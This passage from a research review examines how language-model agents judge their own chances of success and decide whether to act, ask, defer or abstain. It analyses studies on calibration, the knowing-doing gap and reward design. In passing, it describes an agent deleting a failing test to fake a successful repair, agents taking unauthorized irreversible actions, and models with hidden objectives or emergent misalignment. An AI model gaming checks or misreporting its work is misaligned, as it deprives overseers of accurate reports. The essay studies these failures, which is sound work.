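Yona and colleagues think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors because a model only has to match its words to its own state, not to the outside world. They accept that a model could learn to imitate the style of careful hedging, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure.

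The proposal has an advantage over abstention because it lets the reader decide how much confidence is enough. An engineer who reads "probably this function" knows how serious a mistake would be for her, and the agent may not. Ji and colleagues stress that this works only if the interface lets her understand the signal and act on it.

But an agent about to send refunds to a thousand customers can't send them tentatively. If it notes that it is 60 percent sure and sends them anyway, the money will be gone before anyone reads the note. The agent still has to compare its chance of success with a threshold, and for that it needs to know B, C and k as well as its own uncertainty.

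Intrinsic confidence is also the wrong number to put into the formula, because it measures consistency, which is high even when an agent makes the same mistake every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. They propose that agents use uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. This works for searching, since an unnecessary search usually wastes only a little time, but it doesn't show when an irreversible step is safe.

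### What each option requires

An agent that decides not to proceed has several alternatives, and it needs more than a low estimate of success to choose among them.

| Option | What the agent needs to know | When the option is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | How sure it is of each claim | The step takes effect before anyone reads the hedge |
| Look up | What fact is missing, and where to find it | The request itself is ambiguous |
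| Ask | Which readings of the request call for different actions | The user doesn't know the answer |
| Defer | How well the other person or system would do | The other would do no better |
| Stop | That no other option is worth its cost | Half-finished work would cause harm |
| Undo | That a step has gone wrong and is reversible | Nobody notices the failure in time |

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, show that an agent that is unsure what its user wants may not need to ask. If one action is acceptable under every reading of the request, the agent should take it. If each reading is achievable but no action suits them all, it should ask. If the request is impossible as it stands, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. The engineer's request to "stop the double charges" might include refunding past customers. The agent can fix the code under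 either reading, but must ask before it sends refunds.

An agent should ask the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent the most, provided that the gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. The right response depends on the problem. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent should ask about a missing detail, refuse a self-contradictory request and explain why, seek confirmation before a risky action, and admit when it lacks the tools for the job.

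The threshold is lower when a step can be undone. Suppose the company keeps a backup, which lets it catch four out of five faulty repairs in time to reverse them at a cost of 1 each. The average cost of a failure falls from 9 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, and the threshold falls from 0.85 to about 0.58. Without a backup, timing matters more. Lin and colleagues explain that an agent that waits before asking for help may get better evidence about whether it needs any, but may also take an irreversible step in the meantime that leaves a helper little to save.

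Two situations with the same risk of failure can call for different actions, which is the most serious objection to a threshold on a single number. Suppose the coding agent has a 20 percent chance of completing a repair. It should ask if the repair needs a file that the engineer can supply, but stop if it needs a feature that the payment provider doesn't offer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested how often this happens in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents work through text commands. They restarted runs from the same point to compare continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent.

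Better calibration could not fix this, because recalibrating a score leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Zhang, Wan and colleagues reduced one score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it did not improve. Decisions did improve when the controller predicted the value of a handover. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the results of each option succeeded in 45 percent of runs and handed over in 35 percent. A controller that used predicted failure succeeded in 37 percent and handed over in 48 percent. The original agents were small, and the benefit was slight on two reasoning benchmarks.

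Intervening can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interrupting agents when a critic predicted failure made results worse where the agents usually succeeded and improved them by only about 1 to 3 percentage points where they usually failed. The deferral cost k should therefore include the chance of disrupting work that would have succeeded.

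Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, compared asking, searching, taking a reversible step and taking an irreversible one. They tried every permitted option from 1,036 saved points in simulated tasks and scored each result on success, with deductions for interaction and for unauthorized irreversible actions. Always asking and always taking the irreversible step both scored far worse than always searching. This ranking depends on the scoring weights. The penalty for an unauthorized irreversible action was only as large as the reward for completing a task, and a heavier one could make asking look better. When the researchers repeated the trials, the best option changed at 345 of 725 points.

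Liu, Jiao and colleagues' trained controller raised agents' average task scores when it intervened at about a fifth of decision points, but lowered them when it intervened at nearly all of them. Even the version that intervened less led to more unauthorized irreversible actions than the agents took without it, so the researchers describe the gain as an improvement in competence, not safety.

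## Whether agents act on what they know about themselves

When the coding agent goes ahead with a repair that fails, it may have overestimated its chances, or it may have ignored a low estimate. The second problem is the knowing-doing gap. In the formula for silent failures, S = F(1 − dc), overestimating means a low d and ignoring a low estimate means a low c.

Studies disagree on whether models more often estimate their own abilities poorly or fail to act on their estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices mostly fit their estimates, which makes poor estimates the main problem. Wang and a recent study of tool use instead attribute the problem to models not acting on their estimates.

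*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents on long decision tasks, traces the term "knowing-doing gap" to studies of games and of bandits (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs). It objects that earlier evidence often comes from comparing an agent with an ideal player who has information the agent lacks. The agent's shortfall then reflects both what it didn't know and what it knew but didn't use.

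In people, self-assessment does seem to guide action. *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice* (Metcalfe and Finn, 2008) reached this conclusion. Students might restudy difficult words simply because the words are difficult, so a convincing test of causation has to separate students' judgments from the difficulty of the words. Few experiments on language models separate self-assessment from difficulty in this way.

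### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. In a single reply, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see its earlier decisions and results, and the prompt included an instruction to be more careful after failures.

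The researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slightly adjusted sets for two models released later. They arranged solvable and unsolvable tasks in all 2^9 = 512 possible orders, so half of the contracts were within a model's ability. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would earn zero on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

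By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned almost nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved the most. Their AUROC hardly rose, so the improvement came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Every model still predicted success more than half the time on average, although it failed half the time.

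Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the choices were rational given these inflated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cutoff that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs reproduced nearly all of the decisions. They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If a model with total profit w is indifferent at a cutoff of p, then

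p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value it places on a given total. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 when w is 0, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this sense, which helps explain why a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

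Both tests are weaker than they look. A model that accepts 95 percent of contracts fits a cutoff of zero 95 percent of the time, even if its estimates have nothing to do with its choices. The fit means more for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half. The second test was whether u always rises with profit, and it could hardly fail. The equation rearranges to

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

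so if one extra dollar has positive value, every extra dollar does, whatever the cutoffs between 0 and 1. The experiment does show that estimates and choices largely agree when a model gives them together. It doesn't show that the estimates cause the choices.

### Deciding when to use a calculator

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied the simpler choice of whether to use a tool. A small model may need a calculator for a sum that a large one does reliably, but earlier work had labeled each question as needing a tool or not, regardless of the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model unless it was right all ten times.

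They then offered four small models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 TruthfulQA questions. Whether a model used the tool did not match whether it needed it on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38 percent of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when needed on only 4 percent. Llama 3.2 3B failed to use it when needed on 39 percent.

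These rates give a needless use of the calculator the same weight as a missed one, although a needless use wastes almost nothing. The labels are also strict, because one mistake in ten attempts is enough to make the calculator "necessary". A model that gets a problem right 93 percent of the time has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts.

To find where the errors arose, the researchers trained two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other whether it would use it. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe was right and the model's action was wrong, often even when the probe's confidence was very high. Just before the model's output, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a change along the "need" direction would hardly affect the "use" reading.

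Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often recognize the need for a tool but don't act on it. However, a probe learns from labels that the researchers supply, so its success shows that the activations contain information about need, but not that the model uses it as information about need. For example, activations reflect how long a sum is, and a probe can learn from the labels that long sums are hard. Cheng and colleagues could change a model's choice by altering its activations along the "use" direction, but they acknowledge that their evidence about "need" is only correlational.

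In their most useful test, the "need" probe controlled whether the tool was used on new questions. The table gives the percentage of choices that did not match whether the question needed the tool. For comparison, the middle column gives the percentage for never using the tool, calculated from the share of all questions that needed it.

| Model and questions | Model decides | Never use the tool | Probe decides |
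|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42 | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 38 | 41 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 29 | 28 | 16 |

For Qwen on arithmetic, removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. The Llama results are much better evidence of a gap between knowledge and action, because never using the tool would have helped little or not at all. Llama's activations contained information that would have improved its choices, but it didn't use it well.

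Cheng and colleagues repeated the probing on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and again found directions nearly at right angles, but they did not trace the model's errors. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) suggests that large models also have this gap. It takes the share of cases where a model judges correctly but acts wrongly and subtracts the share where it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that required tools, the difference was 43 percentage points for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and 2 points for a version that reasons before acting. A difference near zero could also mean that the two mismatches are equally common, but the drop suggests that reasoning can help a model act on what it knows.

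### MIRROR's four conditions

Wang's Experiment 9 tests whether giving models more information about themselves changes what they do. It uses 16 models and 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. A model can answer a part itself, use a tool, or defer. A subject is "weak" for a model if the model's accuracy on freely answered questions in that subject is below its own median. The Confident Failure Rate is the share of weak-subject parts that the model answers itself and gets wrong.

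| Condition | Who decides, and with what information | Confident Failure Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, without its scores | 0.600 |
| 2 | The model, with its scores in each subject | 0.605 |
| 3 | The model, with its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| 4 | An outside program, using the scores | 0.143 |

The second condition is the best evidence for a knowing-doing gap. If the models had lacked only information about their weaknesses, their scores should have helped, but the failure rate hardly changed (p = 0.90). Adding instructions reduced it significantly, which suggests that the models could use the information to some extent but didn't do so without being told. Under the threshold rule, an agent that knows it is weak in a subject has no reason to defer unless a wrong answer is worse than a deferral, so some of the gap may come from unclear goals rather than weak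 control.

Wang puts more weight on the fourth condition, where the rate was 76 percent lower than in the first, and concludes that outside control, not better self-knowledge, is the way to make agents safer. But much of this drop follows from how failures are counted. A failure counts only if the model itself answers a weak-subject part, and the outside program is there to prevent that. When Wang applied the rule to every weak subject in a separate analysis, the rate fell to zero. Banning the coding agent from payment code would eliminate its failures there in the same way.

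The same analysis gives evidence that the models assessed themselves poorly. Handing over every weak subject covered 48 percent of all parts. When Wang instead selected the same share using three signals of the model's confidence, confident failures in weak subjects fell by 49 to 52 percent. Handing over parts at random would have reduced them by about 48 percent, so the confidence signals were barely better than chance at finding the failures, which points to a low d rather than a low c.

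A fairer measure of outside control is how many parts end up correct, whoever does them. It depends on the helpers:

| Helpers' accuracy | Parts correct when the model decides | Parts correct with outside control |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2% (observed) | 37% | 47% |
| 70% | 37% | 57% |
| 80% | 37% | 62% |
| 100% | 37% | 72% |

The observed accuracy comes from 540 parts that people or tools handled. At that accuracy, outside control still adds 10 percentage points. But if the helpers were equally accurate on every part, handing over everything would have done slightly better, with 50 percent correct. Handing over a random half would have added more than 6 points, because the helpers were more accurate than the models, so knowing the weak subjects accounts for less than 4 of the 10 points. The subject scores were still informative, since the figures imply that the models were right on about 45 percent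 of the parts they kept and would have been right on only 30 percent of those they handed over.

Wang also combines self-knowledge and action in a Knowing-Doing Index:

index = MIRROR gap − (1 − Confident Failure Rate).

A negative index is supposed to mean that a model knows better than it acts, and 13 of the 16 models have a negative index. But the MIRROR gap is a poor measure of self-knowledge, since it only compares accuracy in two answer formats. The index also becomes more negative as the failure rate falls. With a gap of 0.15, a model that fails on 90 percent of weak-subject parts has an index of 0.05, while one that never fails has an index of −0.85. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest index, 0.279, and a failure rate of 1.000. Wang describes the index as secondary and doesn't base the main conclusion on it.

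Several of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the reduction under outside control as 76 percent in some places and 62 percent in another, and a check with the same definition of a weak subject gives 53 percent (from 0.516 to 0.242). The first condition's rates for individual models average 0.655, not 0.600. DeepSeek-R1's index is listed as −0.028, but the formula gives −0.474. When Wang reran 100 of the tasks with more randomness in the models' answers, Mistral Large's starting failure rate was 0.260 instead of 0.907. The direction of the results seems more reliable than their size.

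Twenty people who tried the same kind of tasks had no confident failures. But they also scored almost perfectly on the questions used to find their weak subjects, so they had few weaknesses to manage.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A model that reasons in writing can express doubt and then ignore it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that nobody could answer as written. One question gives the dose per kilogram of a dog's medicine and asks how much to give her, but doesn't give her weight. A good response asks for the weight or says it is missing.

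Larger models did hardly any better. Two models trained to reason abstained 24 percent less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less often, on unanswerable ones. It also tended to invent the missing facts.

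The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. This looks like a gap between knowing and doing, but the doubts were not always informative. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also got more false alarms on answerable questions, particularly with s1.1. Its training had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize itself, so some of its doubts may have been habit. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers further evidence for a gap, reporting that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the latter.

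Instructions helped here too. When Kirichenko and colleagues told models which kinds of question they shouldn't answer, the models abstained more often, without declining many more questions they should have answered. Apparently, they could already recognize some of the questions they shouldn't answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The test concerns flaws in the questions more than limits of the models, so it is only indirect evidence about self-knowledge.

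Newer agents are still worse at holding back than at acting. *AgentAbstain* gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one they should complete and one they should abstain from. On average, they were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete and 59.1 percent of those they should abstain from. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, with 91.7 and 43.6 percent, and only Claude Opus 4.7 did not do worse when it should abstain. These scores show a bias toward action, but they don't show whether the agents missed the problem or noticed it and continued.

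### Evidence that confidence drives choices

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured GPT-4o's confidence separately from its decisions to abstain. They first had the model answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of its answers. They then asked the same questions again and allowed it to abstain. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of when it abstained than the difficulty of the question, its wording, or how easy the relevant facts were to look up.

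To test for a causal effect, they altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Using questions the model had answered correctly, they subtracted its average activations on low-confidence answers from those on high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more, with abstention rates ranging from 7.0 to 66.5 percent. This is the closest machine counterpart to Metcalfe and Finn's finding about people.

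One weakness in this evidence is that the researchers defined "confidence" here as how strongly the model favored its best answer over abstaining. Their alteration may therefore have directly changed the model's tendency to abstain, as well as its belief that it was right. A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of confidence also included the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same thing as the choice it was meant to explain.

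GPT-4o also seems to have used its confidence only loosely. It abstained on 57 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64 to 69 percent. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those where it was most confident, its accuracy would probably have been above 90 percent. One possible reason is that the prompt told it some questions might have no correct option, so it may have been looking for faulty questions as well as judging its own knowledge.

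The choice of models may also make control look more common than it is. Kumaran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. A model that abstains so rarely is a likely candidate for a gap between what it knows about itself and what it does.

### What could reconcile the findings

One explanation is that asking for an estimate changes the choice. In the contract experiment, a model wrote its estimated chance of success and then, a few words later, its decision. Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have just written, so writing the estimate may have changed the decision.

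In a further test, Cheng and colleagues asked their four models whether they needed a tool, yes or no, before letting them answer. On arithmetic, the models then acted against their stated judgment on only 2 to 20 percent of problems. Their use of the calculator differed from what they had done without the question on 18 to 49 percent. But the stated judgments were poor, with a correlation with actual need of only 0.07 to 0.23. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B said no to every TruthfulQA question and never searched, so its actions always matched its judgments, but it was wrong whenever it needed to search.

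The same models can therefore produce both patterns. Their choices often go against information in their activations when they aren't asked about their needs, but when they are asked, their choices mostly follow a stated judgment that is itself unreliable, as in the contract experiment. Qwen3-4B was an exception on TruthfulQA, where it contradicted its stated judgment 36 percent of the time. An engineer who tests the coding agent by asking for an estimate before each step may therefore learn little about how it behaves when nobody asks.

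Stated confidence may also reflect a model's readiness to go ahead more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reached this conclusion by recording confidence before offering a choice to commit or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that stated confidence helped predict abstention, even though it was worse than answer probabilities at predicting correctness. If stated confidence does reflect readiness, a model that is too eager to accept contracts would also report high chances of success, and its choices would look rational even though its estimates did not cause them.

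A third difference is the stakes. Barkan and colleagues gave every contract the same reward and penalty, so they could not test whether models adjust their cutoff when the penalty for failure rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in the models' confidence or their decisions to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, the confidence needed to justify answering should rise from about 9 percent to 99 percent over this range.

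Models do better when someone gives them the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated percentage, and the models abstained more as that percentage rose. For Gemma, this worked only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the most effective. On their own, models may be failing to work out a threshold from the consequences of success and failure. If so, the engineer could calculate the threshold herself and tell the coding agent to ask whenever its estimate is below 85 percent, though this would help only if the estimate were reasonably accurate.

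A better experiment would measure an agent's confidence in one conversation and its choice in another, so that neither could influence the other. It would vary the penalty for failure and ask for an estimate beside the choice in only half of the trials. It would also need a fair standard of comparison. *STOCKTAKE* uses an ideal decision-maker with only the information the agent has. An agent scores 1 if it matches this standard and 0 if it does no better than a simple rule that ignores the warning signs. *STOCKTAKE* separately measures how quickly the agent detects a hidden change, such as a shift in demand, and how often it acts on a correct diagnosis.

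## Training self-assessment and building it into agents

A coding agent that attempts a repair despite estimating a low chance of success may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a repair scores 1 if it passes the tests, while a failed repair and a question to the engineer both score 0. The threshold for going ahead is then zero, so to maximize its expected score, the agent should attempt even a repair with a 1 percent chance of success.

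### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets three right. The guessing model scores 73 and the abstaining model scores 70, even though the guessing model gave 27 wrong answers.

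Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule for proceeding, answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, so the guesser's score falls to 73 − 27 = 46 and the cautious model's stays at 70. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests of hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also means that one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting its caution, whereas a hidden threshold favors whichever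 model happens to be cautious to the right degree. However, stating the threshold leaves part of an agent's job untested, since the coding agent may have to work out for itself how bad a double charge would be.

The proof doesn't show how much of real models' guessing comes from the way they are scored. Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin earlier, in the initial training on text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Better grading could teach the model to withhold those answers, but it couldn't teach it the correct birthdays.

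### Rewarding honest confidence

Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence and include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a right answer and then subtract the answer's Brier score as a penalty. If the model states confidence q and the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

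The last term is zero only when q equals p, so an honest report is best. With p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting certainty gives 0.20. The average reward for an honest report is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The point for a right answer is necessary because a model rewarded only for accurate forecasts could fail on purpose and predict the failure. Even with that point, the problem returns if the Brier penalty is replaced with the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule. An honest attempt with a 0.6 chance of success would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate error reported with zero confidence. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues show that their result holds only when the rule is bounded and correctness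 has enough weight.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions lacked information needed to answer them. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including mathematics, science and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six new sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
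|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error equaled its error rate on both kinds of question (0.37 and 0.46), so it must have reported nearly 100 percent confidence almost every time. The Brier reward corrected most of this with little loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to new questions, but the calibration error on them was still large (0.21), and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

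Training on mathematics gave less clear results. The separate classifier had a higher AUROC on mathematics itself (0.78 against 0.67), and the model trained with the Brier reward was only slightly ahead on new subjects (0.60 against 0.55). Training the model first to imitate written analyses of uncertainty raised its AUROC on new subjects to 0.66 but lowered its accuracy there from 51 to 44 percent. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states about its reasoning. Damani and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results don't show whether the reward would improve an agent's forecasts on long tasks.

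### Learning when to delegate

A model can instead learn to choose between doing a task and handing it over. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) first tested how models make this choice without training them for it. They gave 490 mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to a high-school competition, to models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. Before attempting a problem, a model had to decide whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. In a separate run, it attempted every problem. All the models chose to solve more problems than they got right, and some delegated almost nothing. This compares only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the models delegated the right problems.

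Yang and colleagues then trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model attempted every training problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right attempts, because lucky guesses are more common there. The model wrote a short analysis and a decision, which earned +1 if it matched the problem's label as solvable or not, and −1 otherwise.

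The training algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of 16 decisions on the same problem. If all 16 are "solve", the rewards are identical and the algorithm learns nothing. This was a serious obstacle for the Qwen3 models, which almost always chose to solve. The researchers therefore began training with only the problems on which a model's decisions were split. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

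The main measure was macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to the two decisions, so a model can't score well by always choosing one. Qwen3-4B improved from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science, without losing its ability to solve problems. In contrast, models trained to copy the bare labels kept, on average, only 34 percent of their original accuracy on mathematics and 20 percent on science. Training can therefore make a model's self-assessment out of date, and Yang and colleagues measured each model's abilities again before judging its decisions.

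They also tested transfer to 722 Python problems, without further training. The mathematics-trained Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.64, up from 0.36, and the science-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.63, up from 0.41. But both remained too optimistic. The smaller model chose to solve 83 percent of the problems, although its attempts succeeded only 58 percent of the time. The larger model chose to solve 89 percent, and its attempts succeeded 68 percent of the time. Transfer between mathematics and science was uneven. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on mathematics after training on science, but only 0.51 on science after training on mathematics.

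The models' decisions on the Python problems followed their own success rates more closely than the success rates of OLMoE, an unrelated model. The decisions had correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 with a model's own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's, and 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's after controlling for the model's own. This suggests that the models had learned more than which problems are generally hard. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because an outside program trained on the same labels might have learned the same thing.

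The mathematics labels are too generous for risky work, because one success in five attempts is enough to teach the model to go ahead. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a coding agent with that success rate would usually fail. Developers could use a stricter label, since requiring three successes out of five worked about as well in training. However, a yes-or-no decision still applies the same threshold to every task. If the model gave a numerical estimate instead, engineers could set a higher threshold for changing payment code than for fixing a typo.

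### Admitting violations and errors

An agent could also report what it did wrong after finishing the work. According to Yona and colleagues, Joglekar and co-authors (2025) trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, but the ability did not transfer to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues think this is because a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally. If the coding agent deletes a failing test to make its repair look successful, its record of the work includes the deletion, so it only has to report it honestly. If it makes a false assumption about the payment provider, it may have no representation of the error to report. This explanation is plausible, though training can also fail to transfer for other reasons, such as a narrow set of examples.

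*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit simple factual errors so that they will also report hidden objectives. Its 770 training examples come from 385 high-school-level questions, each with one right and one wrong answer written in advance as the model's reply. The user then asks whether the reply was true, and the model learns to answer honestly. Because the researchers supplied the wrong answers, a model could often recognize them from what it already knew. The examples therefore train a model to be honest about errors it can detect more than they train it to detect its own errors.

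Models' self-reports about their behavior may be less informative than they seem. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's objections or misuse a tool, then measured how often they did. The predictions and the measured behavior had a correlation of only 0.04. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well (0.28). Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behavior being predicted, and the gains did not transfer broadly.

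*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that began to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on narrow data. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior when the data covered some subjects but not others. An engineer who relied only on an agent's own account could therefore miss a change in its behavior.

### Training a model to act on what it knows

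Better reports don't help if the agent ignores them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a game in which a model repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. A standard strategy, UCB, adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far and chooses the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed.

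The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write out this strategy, calculate the totals and choose a button. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction says 64 percent). The model failed to act on knowledge of a task rather than knowledge of itself, so this is only a partial analogy for an agent that ignores its own limits.

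Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice and received rewards from the game. Both chose better buttons afterward, and the smaller one explored more of them. In separate training on tic-tac-toe, the smaller model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. These gains were on the kinds of game used in training. The main experiments measured the gap between reasoning and action only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which did not receive this training, so the trained models may have improved partly by reasoning better, not just by acting on their reasoning.

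When the researchers made sure that the largest model had tried every button once, it performed almost as well as UCB.

### Monitors, stopping rules and routing

Developers can also put such rules in an agent's harness without changing the model. Liu and colleagues describe several systems that separate monitoring from problem solving. Meta-R1 adds explicit metacognitive functions to a reasoning model. Monitor-Generate-Verify, based on psychological theories of metacognition, assesses a problem before answering and checks the answer afterward. Both reportedly improve reasoning, but Liu and colleagues warn that the evidence for such designs can be thin. More checking can also do harm. In one study they review, small reasoning models that reflected on their work corrected some errors but introduced new ones.

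A monitor can be as simple as a classifier that reads the model's activations. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, such a classifier scored about 0.70 on mathematics, compared with about 0.84 for the models trained to assess themselves. But it can't damage the model's problem-solving ability, because it doesn't change the model. Damani and colleagues tested a separate classifier that was itself a language model and read the finished answer. It lost more of its discrimination on new subjects than the model trained with the Brier reward.

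Stopping rules can save computation. Liu and colleagues describe one method that detects signs of reflection as a model reasons and ends the reasoning once it seems sufficient. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35 percent with little loss of accuracy. An engineer also needs a rule for abandoning a repair that is going badly. For example, the harness could stop the coding agent after three failed test runs and call her. Such a rule works even if the agent is confident, though it will sometimes stop the agent when its next attempt would have succeeded.

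Routing by past performance also avoids relying on the agent's confidence. The harness records how often the agent succeeds at each kind of task and redirects the kinds it handles poorly, as the outside program did in MIRROR. This requires enough results for each kind. If the agent has succeeded at 14 of 20 payment repairs, its estimated success rate is 70 percent, with a standard error of about 10 points. For a new kind of repair, there is no record to use.

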